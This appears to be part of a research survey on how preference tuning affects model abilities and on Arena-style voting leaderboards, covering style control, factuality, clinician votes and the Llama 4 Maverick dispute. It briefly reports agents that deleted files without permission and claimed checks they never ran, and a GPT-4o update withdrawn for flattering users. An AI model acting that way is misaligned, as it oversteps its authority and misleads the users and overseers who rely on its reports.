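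Lambert argues that preference tuning can severely harm a model's mathematics and coding skills when developers push it too far to raise chat scores, but that RLHF done well raises many benchmark scores. Developers who measure both chat performance and these skills can limit the damage through their choice of checkpoint, as with Olmo 3.

### Do large models lose the most?

InstructGPT's results somewhat support the idea that tuning hurts large models most, since they have more ability to lose. The table shows the change in points from GPT-3 to RLHF without the original text, again with worked examples in the prompt.

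| Task | 1.3 billion | 6 billion | 175 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 | −10.8 | −10.0 | −17.8 |
| QuAC | −4.2 | −1.2 | −9.4 |
| Translation | −9.7 | −5.5 | −13.4 |
| DROP | −3.8 | −3.0 | −7.5 |
| HellaSwag | −2.0 | −0.6 | −3.2 |
| Working out what a pronoun refers to (WSC) | +3.8 | −5.8 | −14.4 |
| Judging whether a review is positive (SST) | −4.8 | −5.0 | 0.0 |
| RTE | +2.1 | −9.7 | +9.7 |

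The largest model lost the most on six of the eight tasks, both in absolute terms and as a share of its starting score, so its higher starting scores don't explain the larger losses. But losses did not grow steadily with size, since the middle model lost the least on five of those six tasks.

The training settings may have contributed to the heavy losses at 175 billion parameters. The researchers tried a range of learning rates on the two smaller models but, because of the cost, only two on the largest. Mixing in the original text removed most of the pattern. SQuADv2 scores then changed by −0.5, +1.5 and +0.2 points from the smallest model to the largest. The heavy losses therefore came from tuning without that text and were not an unavoidable result of size.

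Later evidence mostly points the other way. Bai and colleagues found losses in small models and gains in large ones. They suggest that large models forget less when they learn something new, and warn that research on small models alone could lead to wrong conclusions. Askell and colleagues had seen a similar pattern on programming tests when they used a long prompt instead of tuning. In Harmon and colleagues' 2026 comparison, larger Qwen2.5 models lost fewer right answers, with losses falling from 8.5% at 3 billion parameters to 6.7% at 32 billion. The coding models' losses fell more, from 13.0% to 8.4%.

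Harmon and colleagues cite two exceptions. A study by Luo and colleagues found more forgetting in larger models, but it covered instruction tuning and models with no more than 7 billion parameters. DeepSeek reported that a 67-billion-parameter model got worse at completing sentences after instruction tuning.

Large models do not seem to lose the most ability as a general rule, but the largest models in these comparisons date from 2020 to 2024, so the results are only indirect evidence about the biggest models of 2026. Forgetting is probably a greater concern for a company that tunes a 4-billion-parameter model for a narrow job than for one that tunes a very large model on broad data.

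### Does tuning add ability?

Some researchers argue that the alignment tax is usually negative, because tuning lets people use abilities that a base model has but rarely shows. In an example from Ouyang and colleagues, a user asked what a list does in a short program. GPT-3 replied with four multiple-choice options and no explanation, while InstructGPT explained the list's purpose, though not quite correctly. GPT-3 did answer the question on about half of its attempts, so it had some of the ability, but a user could not rely on it.

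The main objection is that a base model given a bare question is a poor baseline, because someone who knows how to prompt it can get much better results. Labelers preferred the largest InstructGPT to GPT-3 85% of the time, but only 71% when GPT-3's prompt included examples to help it follow instructions. In Bai and colleagues' tests, worked examples removed the larger tuned models' advantage over their base versions. Most of that advantage was therefore ease of use, and tuning had not enabled the models to answer harder questions.

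Better prompting doesn't explain every gain in accuracy from preference tuning. TruthfulQA has questions about common misconceptions, such as whether coughing can stop a heart attack. With six example questions and answers in the prompt, language models judged GPT-3's answers both true and informative 25% of the time. Instruction tuning raised this only to 27%, but RLHF without the original text mixed in raised it to 75%. Adding an instruction to answer carefully did not help GPT-3, which scored 24%.

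Even this improvement may not reflect new knowledge. GPT-3's training data probably contained both the correct answers and the popular mistakes, and RLHF may have trained it to repeat the correct ones. Either way, someone who asks about coughing and heart attacks benefits from the improvement.

The fair baseline depends on what is being tested. Members of the public type ordinary questions, so if the test is how well a model serves them, the base model's failure to answer such questions counts against it, and chat-tuning clearly helps. If the test is whether tuning has destroyed an ability, it is fairer to give the base model worked examples. On that comparison, the large models of Bai and colleagues show no average loss, while InstructGPT tuned without the original training text mixed in shows substantial losses on particular tasks.

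A gain from chat-tuning also doesn't rule out a loss at the preference stage. Instruction tuning may teach a model to answer questions directly, and preference tuning may then undo part of that gain. In Yuan's sorting task, for example, the instruction-tuned model chose the right category 94% of the time, but accuracy fell after preference tuning.

### The results side by side

The comparisons below use different tests and scales, so the sizes of their losses are not directly comparable.

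| Study | Comparison | Loss or gain |
|---|---|---|
| Ouyang and colleagues | GPT-3 175B before tuning and after RLHF | Lost 17.8 points on SQuADv2, 13.4 on translation and 7.5 on DROP; gained 9.7 on RTE |
| Ouyang and colleagues | The same, with original text mixed into RLHF | Gained 0.2 points on SQuADv2; lost 3.2 on translation and 1.9 on DROP |
| Bai and colleagues | Base models and the same models after RLHF | Small models lost; 13B and 52B models gained without worked examples and stayed level with them |
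| OpenAI's GPT-4 report | GPT-4 before tuning and after RLHF | Gained 0.3 points on exams; calibration got worse |
| Harmon and colleagues | Qwen2.5 base and chat models, 3B to 32B | Lost 6.7% to 8.5% of answers; gained 8.2% to 11.0% |
| Kim and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B chat model before and after further DPO | Lost 5.4 points on average |
| Feuer and colleagues | Instruction-tuned Llama 3 8B models before and after DPO | Lost 1.0 to 1.8 points on world knowledge |
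| Yuan | Instruction-tuned Qwen3.5-4B before and after DPO | Lost 0.55 points on extraction, 3.52 on tool requests and 30.16 on sorting |
| Alibaba's note, quoted by Lambert | Early Qwen models before and after DPO | Human preference scores rose; benchmark scores fell |
| Olmo 3's developers, as described by Lambert | Checkpoints from the same model's training | The best checkpoints for chat were not the best for mathematics, coding and reasoning |

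## Votes on comparison sites: what wins, and whether it is right

Unlike most of the training experiments, votes on comparison sites cover the big companies' finished products, and members of the public choose the questions. The votes show whether longer answers win with ordinary users, and therefore what a company could gain by producing them. However, they can't reveal which stage of training made a model wordy, or whether it lost any ability.

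Arena is the largest of these sites. It began in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, a project of the research group LMSYS, became a company called LMArena in 2025 and took its present name in January 2026. By June 2026, it had more than 10 million monthly users and had collected over 82 million votes. Arena sells evaluations to AI companies, so it has a commercial interest in people trusting the votes.

### How Arena collects votes

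A user types a prompt and sees answers from two models side by side, without their names. The site reveals the names only after the user picks the better answer, declares a tie or marks both as bad. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* describes a redesign from May 2025 that lets the user continue the conversation after voting. The site then picks two new models and gives both the winning answer as part of the conversation. About 70% of votes are the first in their conversation.

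Voters write the prompts themselves, so they know what they wanted, while a hired rater has to guess. But people often ask about things they don't know, so they may not recognize a wrong answer. After the redesign, about 26% of prompts involved coding, 12% creative writing and 7% mathematics. Slightly more than half were in English.

Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* lists later changes to the method. Since September 2025, the site has removed votes from users whose voting patterns look arbitrary. In March 2026 it began turning 10% of ordinary one-model chats into comparisons, and in May it started counting the votes from them. In these comparisons, users favored the answer on the left and models from the same company as the model they had been talking to. Arena corrected for both biases by adding a term for each to its ranking formula, as it had done for length since 2024.

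### Style control

Arena ranks models with the Bradley–Terry formula, where β is a model's strength:

P(A beats B) = σ(β_A − β_B), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x))

Arena estimates the strengths with a logistic regression, a standard method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes. Each vote becomes a row with one column per model, containing 1 for the model on the left, −1 for the model on the right and 0 for all the others. The regression finds the strengths that make the actual votes most likely. Multiplying a strength by 400/ln(10), or about 174, converts it to the rating points on the leaderboard.

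LMSYS's *Does style matter?*, a blog post from 2024, adds four terms for style:

P(A beats B) = σ(β_A − β_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄)

The z values measure how far the two answers differ in length and in their numbers of lists, headers and bold phrases. The regression estimates the model strengths (β) and the style coefficients (γ) together, so each β now estimates how strong the model would be if both answers had the same length and formatting. It can separate strength from style because a model's answers vary in length and formatting. If a model beats the same rival more often when its answer is unusually long, the regression attributes the extra wins to length rather than to the model's strength.

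A gap of 20 tokens matters more between short answers than between long ones, so LMSYS divides the difference by the total:

(length_A − length_B) / (length_A + length_B)

For answers of 40 and 20 tokens this gives 0.33, and for answers of 520 and 500 tokens it gives 0.02. The post does not define the next step, "normalize", but in regressions of this kind the word usually means subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation. One unit would then be a typical gap between two answers. If the standard deviation were 0.3, for example, that would be the gap between answers of 650 and 350 tokens.

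The table shows the coefficients, and what a lead of one unit would do for a model that is otherwise equal to its rival.

| Feature | Coefficient | Chance of winning | Rating points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.249 | 56.2% | 43 |
| Lists | 0.031 | 50.8% | 5 |
| Headers | 0.024 | 50.6% | 4 |
| Bold text | 0.019 | 50.5% | 3 |

In the LMSYS regression, length matters far more than formatting, but longer answers also tend to have more formatting. When LMSYS left out length, the coefficient rose to 0.111 for lists and 0.056 for bold text. Most of the apparent appeal of lists therefore came from the length of the answers that contained them. When LMSYS left out formatting instead, the length coefficient rose only slightly, to 0.267.

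Bold text had a small effect on these votes, but most LLM judges strongly preferred it in the tests described earlier. This comparison is rough because the two effects are measured in different units.

### How the adjustment changed the rankings

The adjustment moved some well-known models a long way. LMSYS also tried it with length alone and with formatting alone.

| Model | Rank before | Length only | Formatting only | Both |
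|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o (latest) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini, both small, cheap models, had puzzled users by ranking level with much larger ones. Style explains a good part of their high ranks. When Arena adjusted for style on its hard prompts, GPT-4o mini fell from 4th to 11th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 14th to 7th.

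These are changes in rank, and models share a rank when the votes aren't enough to tell them apart. Five models were tied for sixth place before the adjustment, so a modest change in score could move one of them several places.

Claude 3 Opus gained much more from adjusting for formatting than from adjusting for length, even though length has the larger coefficient. A model's gain depends on both the coefficient and how far its answers usually differ from its rivals' answers. Opus presumably wrote answers of fairly normal length but with little formatting.

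### Why the length coefficient doesn't measure error

Voters, like the raters discussed earlier, may choose longer answers only because those answers are better, so the 43 points may not be a reward for padding.

Suppose voters care only about correctness and can always recognize it. They choose the right answer when only one is right, and otherwise choose at random. Suppose also that a model's long answers are right 70% of the time and its short ones 58% of the time. The long answer will be the only correct one more often than the short answer will, by 12 percentage points, so it will win 56% of the votes. That is almost exactly the advantage longer answers have in Arena's data. Voters who can't judge correctness but slightly favor longer answers would produce the same figure.

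In its post, LMSYS describes its own analysis as observational and gives the example of a reasoning question, where writing out the steps makes an answer both longer and more likely to be right. LMSYS said it hoped to run randomized trials that would vary length deliberately.

Style control can therefore lower a model's score too much when its answers are longer because they are better. It also doesn't correct for votes that a model wins with convincing errors in answers of ordinary length. The adjusted score estimates how much people would like the model if style were equal, so it still reflects any mistakes they make in judging the content.

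### Does a cheerful tone win?

In April 2025, LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* extended the method to tone. A Gemini model sorted the tone of each chatbot's replies into five classes, from very negative (dismissive, angry or sarcastic) to very positive (enthusiastic and very cheerful). The table shows how often each tone beat a neutral or a negative one.

| Tone of the answer | Wins against neutral | Wins against negative |
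|---|---|---|
| Very positive | 64% | 78% |
| Positive | 59% | 71% |
| Neutral | – | 64% |
| Very negative | 54% | 65% |
| Negative | 36% | – |

Cheerful answers had higher raw win rates, but much of their advantage probably came from other qualities of the answers or of the models that wrote them. In a regression that controlled for model, length and formatting, the tone coefficients were small, ranging from −0.043 for negative to 0.029 for very positive, compared with 0.238 for length. The coefficient for emojis was practically zero, at −0.004.

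Oddly, very negative answers beat neutral ones. LMArena's examples may explain why. The very negative example flatly and correctly rejects a nonsensical question about moving Egypt across the Golden Gate Bridge. The merely negative example says that a girl whose three brothers each have two sisters has seven sisters, when she has one. If these examples are typical, voters may have been responding partly to correctness. LMArena warns that tone and quality may go together.

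Adjusting for tone lowered the ranks of Grok 3 and an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, and raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's.

### Do other voters also prefer length?

Arena's voters might be unusual. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) provides a check, using votes collected in a different way. Scale AI, which supplies human-labeled data to AI developers, runs a chat application with many models. The application occasionally asks users mid-conversation to compare the current model's next answer with one from another model, whose name is hidden. Users can decline before seeing either answer.

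The median age of these users is 31, and 89% of them have been to college. Most of their prompts are everyday questions and conversation, and only 12% are about coding. People who had voted fewer than 20 times cast 95% of the votes, so the results do not depend on a few frequent voters.

An answer 2,000 tokens shorter than its rival won 20% of the time, and one 2,000 tokens longer won 67%. Users could also call both answers good or both bad, and without these ties the longer answer won about 77% of the time. That is much higher than Arena's 56%, but 2,000 tokens is a large gap, about 1,500 words. The win rates also don't separate length from the strength of the models. Google's Gemini models wrote the longest answers in this comparison, so they would have supplied many of the long winners whatever their quality.

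Scale AI also adjusted its ranking for length. Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 1st to 4th and Gemini 2.5 Flash from 5th to 10th, while Claude Opus 4 rose from 6th to 3rd. Adjusting for formatting alone raised OpenAI's o3 from 9th to 5th. Its answers were often plain text, without headings or bold type.

Users also tended to prefer answers that took longer to load. Scale AI guesses that people associate a wait with careful thought, but accepts that some unmeasured quality of the slower answers may explain the preference. When the company adjusted for loading time alone, the version of Claude Opus 4.1 that reasons before answering fell from 2nd to 7th. Reasoning versions of Claude did better than the ordinary ones on difficult prompts, but such prompts were too rare to affect the overall ranking much.

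### Votes on answers with sources

Models that search the web can cite sources, and a citation can make an answer look more reliable than it is. *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) studied about 12,000 votes on 13 such models. The project ran as a tab within Chatbot Arena, and several of its authors also worked on Arena's rankings, so the study is only partly an independent check.

The length coefficient was 0.334 over all prompts, which means a model had a 58% chance of beating an otherwise equal one if its answer was one unit longer. For simple factual questions the coefficient was 0.156, or a 54% chance. Voters evidently wanted less extra text when they had asked for a single fact, which fits the idea that the preference for length is partly reasonable. Arena noticed that style has a different effect in search, and since August 2025 its search ranking has left out style control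 by default.

The number of citations also predicted votes, with a coefficient of 0.209. To check whether the citations supported their claims, the researchers had a language model compare each claim in about 800 conversations with the page it cited. The coefficient was 0.29 for citations that supported the claim and 0.27 for citations to irrelevant pages, so voters seem to have rewarded the presence of a source without opening it.

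That conclusion is tentative, because an irrelevant citation doesn't make the claim false, and answers with many citations may also be longer or more detailed. Citations that contradicted the claim had no significant effect. Still, if voters had been checking sources, supporting citations should have helped much more than irrelevant ones.

In another experiment, Miroyan and colleagues found some evidence that voters notice substance. They entered Gemini 2.5 Pro in the ordinary text arena with and without web search, and hid the citations. Over 544 votes the two versions did about equally well, but voters preferred the version with search on factual questions. Its answers to those questions more often included exact dates, figures and other details. That difference in detail was too small to rule out chance, and nobody checked whether the details were correct.

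### Are the winners right?

The harshest criticism comes from Surge AI, which reviewed 500 Arena votes and disagreed with 52% of them. In one vote, the winning answer wrongly equated the size of a 9-inch round cake pan (about 64 square inches) with that of a 9-by-13-inch rectangular one (117 square inches). In another, the winning answer placed a line from *The Wizard of Oz* in the wrong scene, while the losing answer was correct.

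Surge AI sells human evaluation, so it competes with Arena. It does not explain how it chose the 500 votes, who reviewed them or how it treated ties. The article describes the 52% as the share of votes that were wrong, but two careful people can disagree about which of two answers is better.

The 52% disagreement figure is also hard to reconcile with other evidence. If there were no ties, it would mean that the votes matched Surge AI's judgment no more often than chance. Three experts who reviewed 100 votes for Miroyan and colleagues agreed with the voter 68% of the time, excluding ties. The sample is small, but the rate is close to the 73% agreement among the contractors who rated answers for InstructGPT. The tone analysis also doesn't support Surge AI's claim that emojis are among the easiest ways to climb the ranking. The two examples show that voters sometimes reward false answers, but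 not how often they do.

In July 2026, Arena published a much larger check of its own. It randomly sampled about 130,000 comparisons from its text arena and 40,000 from its search arena. Software extracted more than 2 million claims from the answers, keeping only those that could be verified on the web. AI search agents then estimated the probability that each claim was true, and Arena adjusted their estimates to match a set of claims it already knew to be true or false.

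About 87% of claims in the text arena and 89% in the search arena were true. Answers averaged 5 claims in the text arena and nearly 10 in the search arena. If 87% of claims are true, an answer with 5 claims contains 0.65 false ones on average, and an answer with 10 contains 1.3. A longer answer can therefore contain more errors even if its claims are just as reliable.

The factual winner of each comparison is then the answer whose claims have the higher average probability of being true. If only one answer makes claims, it ties when they are mostly true and loses when they are mostly false. Arena combines these factual results with the votes in a single Bradley–Terry regression. In the optional factuality ranking, these results have a weight of 25%, but the ordinary ranking still leaves them out.

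Arena found only a weak positive correlation between models' vote scores and their factuality scores. Most of the models that voters liked best lost points as Arena gave factuality more weight. OpenAI's GPT models and the Grok models generally held steady or gained, Claude and Gemini models held steady or lost, and Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 and Baidu's Ernie 5.1 fell sharply. Vote scores have risen over time for nearly all the companies, but only OpenAI has also steadily improved on factuality.

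This is the best evidence so far that popularity on Arena is only weakly related to factual accuracy. It does not show that voters prefer false answers, since that would have produced a negative correlation. When two measures are only weakly related, the leaders on one usually do less well on the other.

Arena compares whole models and does not report how often the winner of a single vote was less accurate than the loser. The check averages over claims, so an answer with one false claim in five scores the same as one with four in twenty, and it doesn't penalize longer answers for their extra errors. A true claim may also be irrelevant to the question.

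### What Arena measures besides votes

Arena now measures several things, including factual accuracy, without asking which answer people prefer. Its Agent Arena, launched in June 2026, ranks models on tasks such as programming and financial analysis. According to Arena, the ranking uses signals from each session, including whether the task succeeded and how the model recovered from errors in using software tools. Arena has already revised some of these signals. In September 2026, it changed the score for responding to corrections because that score had given no credit to models that got things right the first time.

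Arena followed with an Alignment Index in October, which used 90,000 agent sessions to compare 27 models on unauthorized actions, false attribution and false claims to have finished work. Some models deleted files without permission or reported checks they had never performed. Votes on answers are a poor way to detect such false reports, because a person who reads only the final answer could easily miss them.

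Arena's *Product Changelog* describes AutoEvals, introduced in July 2026, which use reward models based on millions of users' preferences to rank models. These scores can arrive faster than votes, but they will also reflect any bias the reward models learned from the voters.

### When the voters are doctors

Expert voters should be better at spotting errors. In *Preferred, Not Safer*, Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues (2026) collected 26,804 blind comparisons of answers to medical questions from more than 736 clinicians in at least 28 countries. The clinicians also scored answers from −2 to +2 on qualities such as accuracy and harmlessness, with negative scores for answers that could mislead or cause harm. Each clinician's choice can therefore be compared with their own view of which answer was safer.

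The researchers had complete data for 5,168 comparisons. The preferred answer scored no higher than the rejected one on harmlessness in 46.0% of cases and on accuracy in 39.0%. They conclude that preference is a poor proxy for safety. But "no higher" includes equal scores, and most of these cases were ties:

| The preferred answer scored | Harmlessness | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Higher | 54.0% | 61.0% |
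| The same | 42.0% | 36.9% |
| Lower | 4.0% | 2.1% |

Clinicians who consider two answers equally safe can reasonably choose between them on other grounds. When their scores differed, they preferred the answer they had rated more harmless 93% of the time and the one they had rated more accurate 97% of the time.

Those percentages may be too flattering, because the same clinician chose the winning answer and gave the scores. A clinician who likes an answer may score it generously on everything, as the crowd workers in Hosking and colleagues' study seemed to do. Clinicians also can't mark an answer down for errors they missed. A better check would need an independent expert to score the answers without knowing which one had won.

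Elhassan and colleagues also tried to predict the clinicians' choices from different sets of features. Their measure of fit, a pseudo-R², is 0 for a formula that does no better than chance and approaches 1 for perfect prediction. Accuracy and harmlessness together reached 0.551. Length, clarity and completeness, which the researchers call surface features, reached 0.588. Whether the answer refused the request or referred the patient elsewhere explained almost nothing.

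The paper presents this as surface features outweighing safety, by 51.6% to 48.3% of the explained variation. However, clarity and completeness in this analysis are the clinicians' ratings, and neither is merely superficial. For example, an answer that leaves out a warning sign is both incomplete and unsafe. The paper does not report how well length alone predicts the choices.

The two sets of features also overlap heavily. With every feature included, the fit was 0.731. Surface features added 0.180 to the fit from accuracy and harmlessness alone, and accuracy and harmlessness added 0.143 to the fit from surface features alone. Either set could explain the rest, which was more than half of the total. Clinicians usually rated the clear, complete answers as accurate and harmless.

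Winning answers tended to be longer, and long answers failed more often. Clinicians gave a negative score for accuracy to 24% of short answers and 50% of long ones, and the figures for harmlessness were almost the same. Length may not be the cause, because the short and long answers addressed different cases, and harder cases may call for longer answers. The harmlessness figures are also hard to reconcile with the paper's results for individual models, none of which failed on harmlessness more than 18% of the time.

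The paper's comparison of whole models has a similar problem. A figure gives a correlation of −0.61 between preference and failures of harmlessness, but it is unclear whether preference means a model's strength or its rank. If it means strength, the correlation would mean that popular models failed less often, which is the opposite of the paper's argument. If it means rank, where 1 is the most popular, they would have failed more often. For the 12 models in the paper's own table, the correlation between preference strength and failure rate is about −0.06, so popularity and harmlessness were practically unrelated and neither reading is supported.

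Even that result is hard to interpret, because the models faced different cases. Only models that accept images read electrocardiograms (traces of the heart's electrical activity), and 87% of answers in that category failed on accuracy. GPT-4o had the lowest preference score and failed on accuracy 35% of the time, but its results include the electrocardiograms, while several of its rivals answered only text questions. Elhassan and colleagues warn against reading the table as a direct comparison of models.

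Their conclusion nevertheless contrasts the most popular model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B, with a "more conservative" one. GPT-OSS failed on harmlessness 18.0% of the time, compared with 7.2% for the more conservative model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which was the clinicians' second favorite of the 12.

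## Released models: what happened when companies optimized for ratings

Two cases from April 2025 show what can happen when companies tune models for people's approval. Meta tuned a version of Llama 4 Maverick that did very well on Arena, then released a different version. OpenAI added ChatGPT users' ratings to GPT-4o's training, then withdrew the new version within days because it flattered people.

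### The Maverick that came second

Meta released Maverick on April 5 as an open-weights model that anyone could download. The announcement included a score of 1417 on Arena, which put Maverick in second place, below Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and above GPT-4o. According to The Verge's *Meta got caught gaming AI benchmarks* (2025), researchers then noticed in Meta's fine print that the score belonged to an "experimental chat version", which the company had "optimized for conversationality".

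Arena tested the released version a few days later. It scored about 1273 and was in 32nd place on April 12, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). By the Bradley–Terry formula, the 144-point gap between the two versions means the experimental one would win about 70% of votes in a direct contest.

The fall in rank makes the released model look worse than it was. Many models had nearly equal scores, and The Decoder points out that the older Qwen 2.5 ranked above Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick* page, which uses an index of benchmark results, ranks the released version 15th of 101 models at release.

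On April 8, Arena published the prompts, answers and votes from more than 2,000 of the experimental version's contests. The model's answers were consistently longer and more heavily formatted than its rivals', and often contained emojis. FastML's *Llama 4 smells bad* mentions one that used family reunions to explain part of how a language model works. A reader on thezvi, a blog about AI, complained that nearly every answer opened with praise such as "That's a very insightful question!" and that simple questions often got more than 1,000 words.

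Mowshowitz (2025), in *Llama Does Not Look Good 4 Anything*, also disliked the answers, calling them "absurdly obnoxious" and wondering whether people really do prefer flattery and padding. Lambert, in Interconnects' *Llama 4* (2025), found the experimental model's character "juvenile" but thought the released model was smart and had a reasonable tone.

There is less evidence about whether the winning answers were correct. For Beebom's *Meta Under Fire for Manipulating Llama 4 Benchmark*, a journalist read the published contests and was baffled that voters consistently preferred answers that were "often incorrect and overly verbose". This is one reader's impression, and the article doesn't include an error count or a comparison with the losing answers.

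When Arena applied style control, which adjusts for length and formatting, the experimental version fell from second place to fifth, so those features explain part of its success. The adjustment did not cover other aspects of style, such as praise and jokes, which may have helped the model reach fifth place, as Arena's tone analysis also suggested.

### What Meta changed

A Meta spokesperson told The Verge that the company experiments with "all types of custom variants" and had optimized this one for chat. In a podcast interview that the programmer Willison (2025) quotes, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said it had been "relatively easy" for the team to tune a version of Maverick that could rank near the top, and that the released version had "no tuning for that at all". He also argued that Arena's prompts are often unlike what ordinary people ask Meta's products.

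Zuckerberg's account is good evidence that a company can raise its Arena score on purpose. The released version may still have had preference tuning. *Llama's Mixture of Vision-Language Experts*, a summary of Meta's announcement, lists supervised learning, reinforcement learning and then DPO among the training steps for the Llama 4 models.

Meta hasn't published how it trained the experimental version, so outsiders don't know whether the extra tuning used paid raters, Arena votes, a reward model or an LLM judge. It is also unclear what role people played in training the ordinary version. In Stanford CRFM's *Meta Transparency Report*, part of an index of how much AI companies disclose, Meta stated that humans did not create new data for its model, though it also licensed data from others.

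The two versions may also have differed in their instructions, their example answers or the checkpoint they started from. The 144 points measure the combined effect of everything Meta changed. A company could have gotten long, cheerful answers partly by asking for them in a hidden prompt, without changing the ratings used in training.

The case provides little evidence about whether the model lost ability, because researchers could run mathematics and coding tests on the released version but not on the experimental one, which Meta did not release. Lambert writes that maximizing Arena scores has ended up "destroying" many open models' performance in such skills, but his article includes no before-and-after scores for them.

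The released Maverick had weaknesses. On a test of understanding long stories, it scored 28.1% with 120,000 tokens of text, compared with 90.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. But if Zuckerberg is right about how Meta tuned the model, tuning for Arena can't have caused those weaknesses. Meta's head of generative AI, Ahmad Al-Dahle, attributed uneven early results to problems in how other companies were running the model. He also denied a rumor that Meta had trained on benchmark test sets.

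### How Arena changed its rules

In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), Arena wrote that Meta "should have made it clearer" that the model was customized for human preference, and promised to change its own policy. The Verge judged that Meta had not explicitly broken the rules. But the policy LMSYS (2024) published in March 2024 limited the public ranking to models that outsiders could use. Nobody outside Meta could use the experimental Maverick except through Arena, so it is hard to see why it qualified.

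Arena's current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, covers this situation more clearly. A company that wants a score listed before a model's general release must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. If the released model differs, Arena removes it from the ranking until it can test the model again. The company must also keep the model available for at least 30 days.

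This should prevent another mismatch like Maverick's if someone detects the difference. It doesn't stop a company from tuning the released model itself for votes. Companies may still test several variants anonymously, see the scores privately and choose which to release.

### *The Leaderboard Illusion*

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined companies' private testing of model variants on Arena, using records of about 2 million contests. The researchers found 27 private variants from Meta on the main site in the run-up to Llama 4, and 10 from Google. Meta's total was 43 when they included Arena's separate ranking for models that read images. They identified the variants by asking each anonymous model who made it, a method they admit is approximate.

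Several of the researchers work at Cohere, an AI company whose models compete on Arena. They began the study after noticing that Arena seemed to show one of their models less often than those of larger companies. Arena has a commercial stake in the dispute too.

The table shows the main charges beside the replies that Arena published.

| Charge | Arena's reply |
|---|---|
| An "unstated policy" let a few favored companies test many variants in private. | The rules on testing unreleased models have been public since March 2024 and apply to every company. Arena tested nine such models for Cohere in early 2025. |
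| Publishing only the best variant can raise a score by about 100 points. | That figure comes from a simulation with an arbitrary spread of scores. The real gain is about 11 points after 50 tests, and new votes remove it. |
| Two identical copies of a model scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. | The margins of error overlap, so the difference is ordinary noise. |
| Companies with closed models receive most of the data. | Open models have a 40.9% share when the count includes models such as Llama and Gemma. |
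| Training on Arena data can improve performance by 112%. | The test used an LLM judge and 500 fixed prompts, without any human votes. |
| Arena quietly stopped showing 205 of 243 models but listed only 47 as retired. | It will mark retired models clearly. |

Both sides are partly right about the policy. Willison (2024) quoted the rule on anonymous testing a year before the dispute, so the practice was publicly known. But Arena promised in its reply to "explicitly state" in future that companies may test multiple variants, which suggests that the earlier rules were unclear about this.

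The dispute about data shares is mostly about definitions. Singh and colleagues estimate that models with downloadable weights received 29.7% of the data and fully open-source models another 8.9%, for a total of 38.6%, which is close to Arena's figure. The two largest companies, OpenAI and Google, still had a big advantage, with about 20% each.

### Does choosing the best variant matter?

A company that tests many variants and keeps the highest-scoring one can gain in two ways, and new votes remove only one of them.

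The first is luck. Suppose 50 equally good variants each get 3,000 votes. Chance would give each score a standard error of roughly 6 points, and the highest score would be about 2.2 standard errors too high on average, or 14 points. This is close to Arena's estimate of 11. As people vote on the released model, its score should drift back to the true value.

The second is a real difference in how much people like the variants. If the true strengths of 27 variants had a standard deviation of 20 points, the best would be about 40 points above the average. A company that identified it would keep that advantage as new votes came in.

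Singh and colleagues' simulation can't establish the size of either gain, because its result depends on the spread they assumed. They also report two different results, about 100 points from 10 variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 variants in another.

Their test on the real site is more useful. They entered two versions of Cohere's Aya Vision 32B model, each slightly better than the other on some benchmarks. One scored 1097 and the other 1059, and nine models ranked between them. The margins of error overlap a little, so part of the gap may be chance.

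Arena considers the second kind of gain a benefit because it helps a company find its best model. According to The Decoder, its organizers wrote that if testing helps models "optimize for millions of people's preferences, that's a positive thing".

That defense is reasonable if the best-liked variant is also the most useful, but Arena itself later found that popularity was only weakly related to factual accuracy. A company that selects among 27 variants by votes alone will favor whatever wins votes, including extra length, even if it never trains on those votes. Choosing a checkpoint this way has much the same effect as the best-of-n sampling described earlier.

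Arena's current rules mainly guard against lucky scores. Arena marks the score of an anonymously tested model as preliminary until enough people have voted on the model after its release. Singh and colleagues went further, recommending that Arena permanently publish every variant's score and limit each company to about three variants at a time.

### Training on Arena's data

To estimate how much Arena data can help, Singh and colleagues instruction-tuned three copies of a 7-billion-parameter Cohere base model. They used the same number of training steps for each copy but a different share of examples from Arena contests. The remaining examples covered mathematics, code, languages and following instructions. GPT-4o then judged the models' answers to Arena-Hard's 500 prompts against those of Llama 3.1 8B.

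| Share of Arena data in training | Win rate on Arena-Hard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled (the source of the 112% figure), while the score on MMLU, a knowledge test, fell slightly. The drop was larger with 30% Arena data than with 70%, so these results aren't evidence that knowledge declines steadily as Arena data increases. The researchers conclude that the gains were specific to Arena-like tests.

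Arena is right that this isn't a 112% gain on Arena itself. But Singh and colleagues had reason to use Arena-Hard, since Arena's organizers designed it to predict Arena rankings and reported a 98.6% correlation between the two. That correlation comes from comparing many existing models, so it may not hold for a model trained specifically on this kind of data, and LLM judges also have their own biases.

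The experiment also doesn't establish what the model learned. The Arena examples may have taught it a style that Arena's users prefer, or how to handle the puzzles and coding questions they like to ask. MMLU is a multiple-choice test, so its flat score doesn't show whether the better-liked chat answers were correct. Because the researchers used instruction tuning, the result is only indirect evidence about tuning on preferences.

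Some of the advantage could also come from familiar questions. Of the prompts that Arena sent to Cohere's models in December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January, so a company with recent data can prepare for some of the next month's questions. Companies that run their own models for Arena see every prompt those models receive, whereas Arena offers other companies only a sample.

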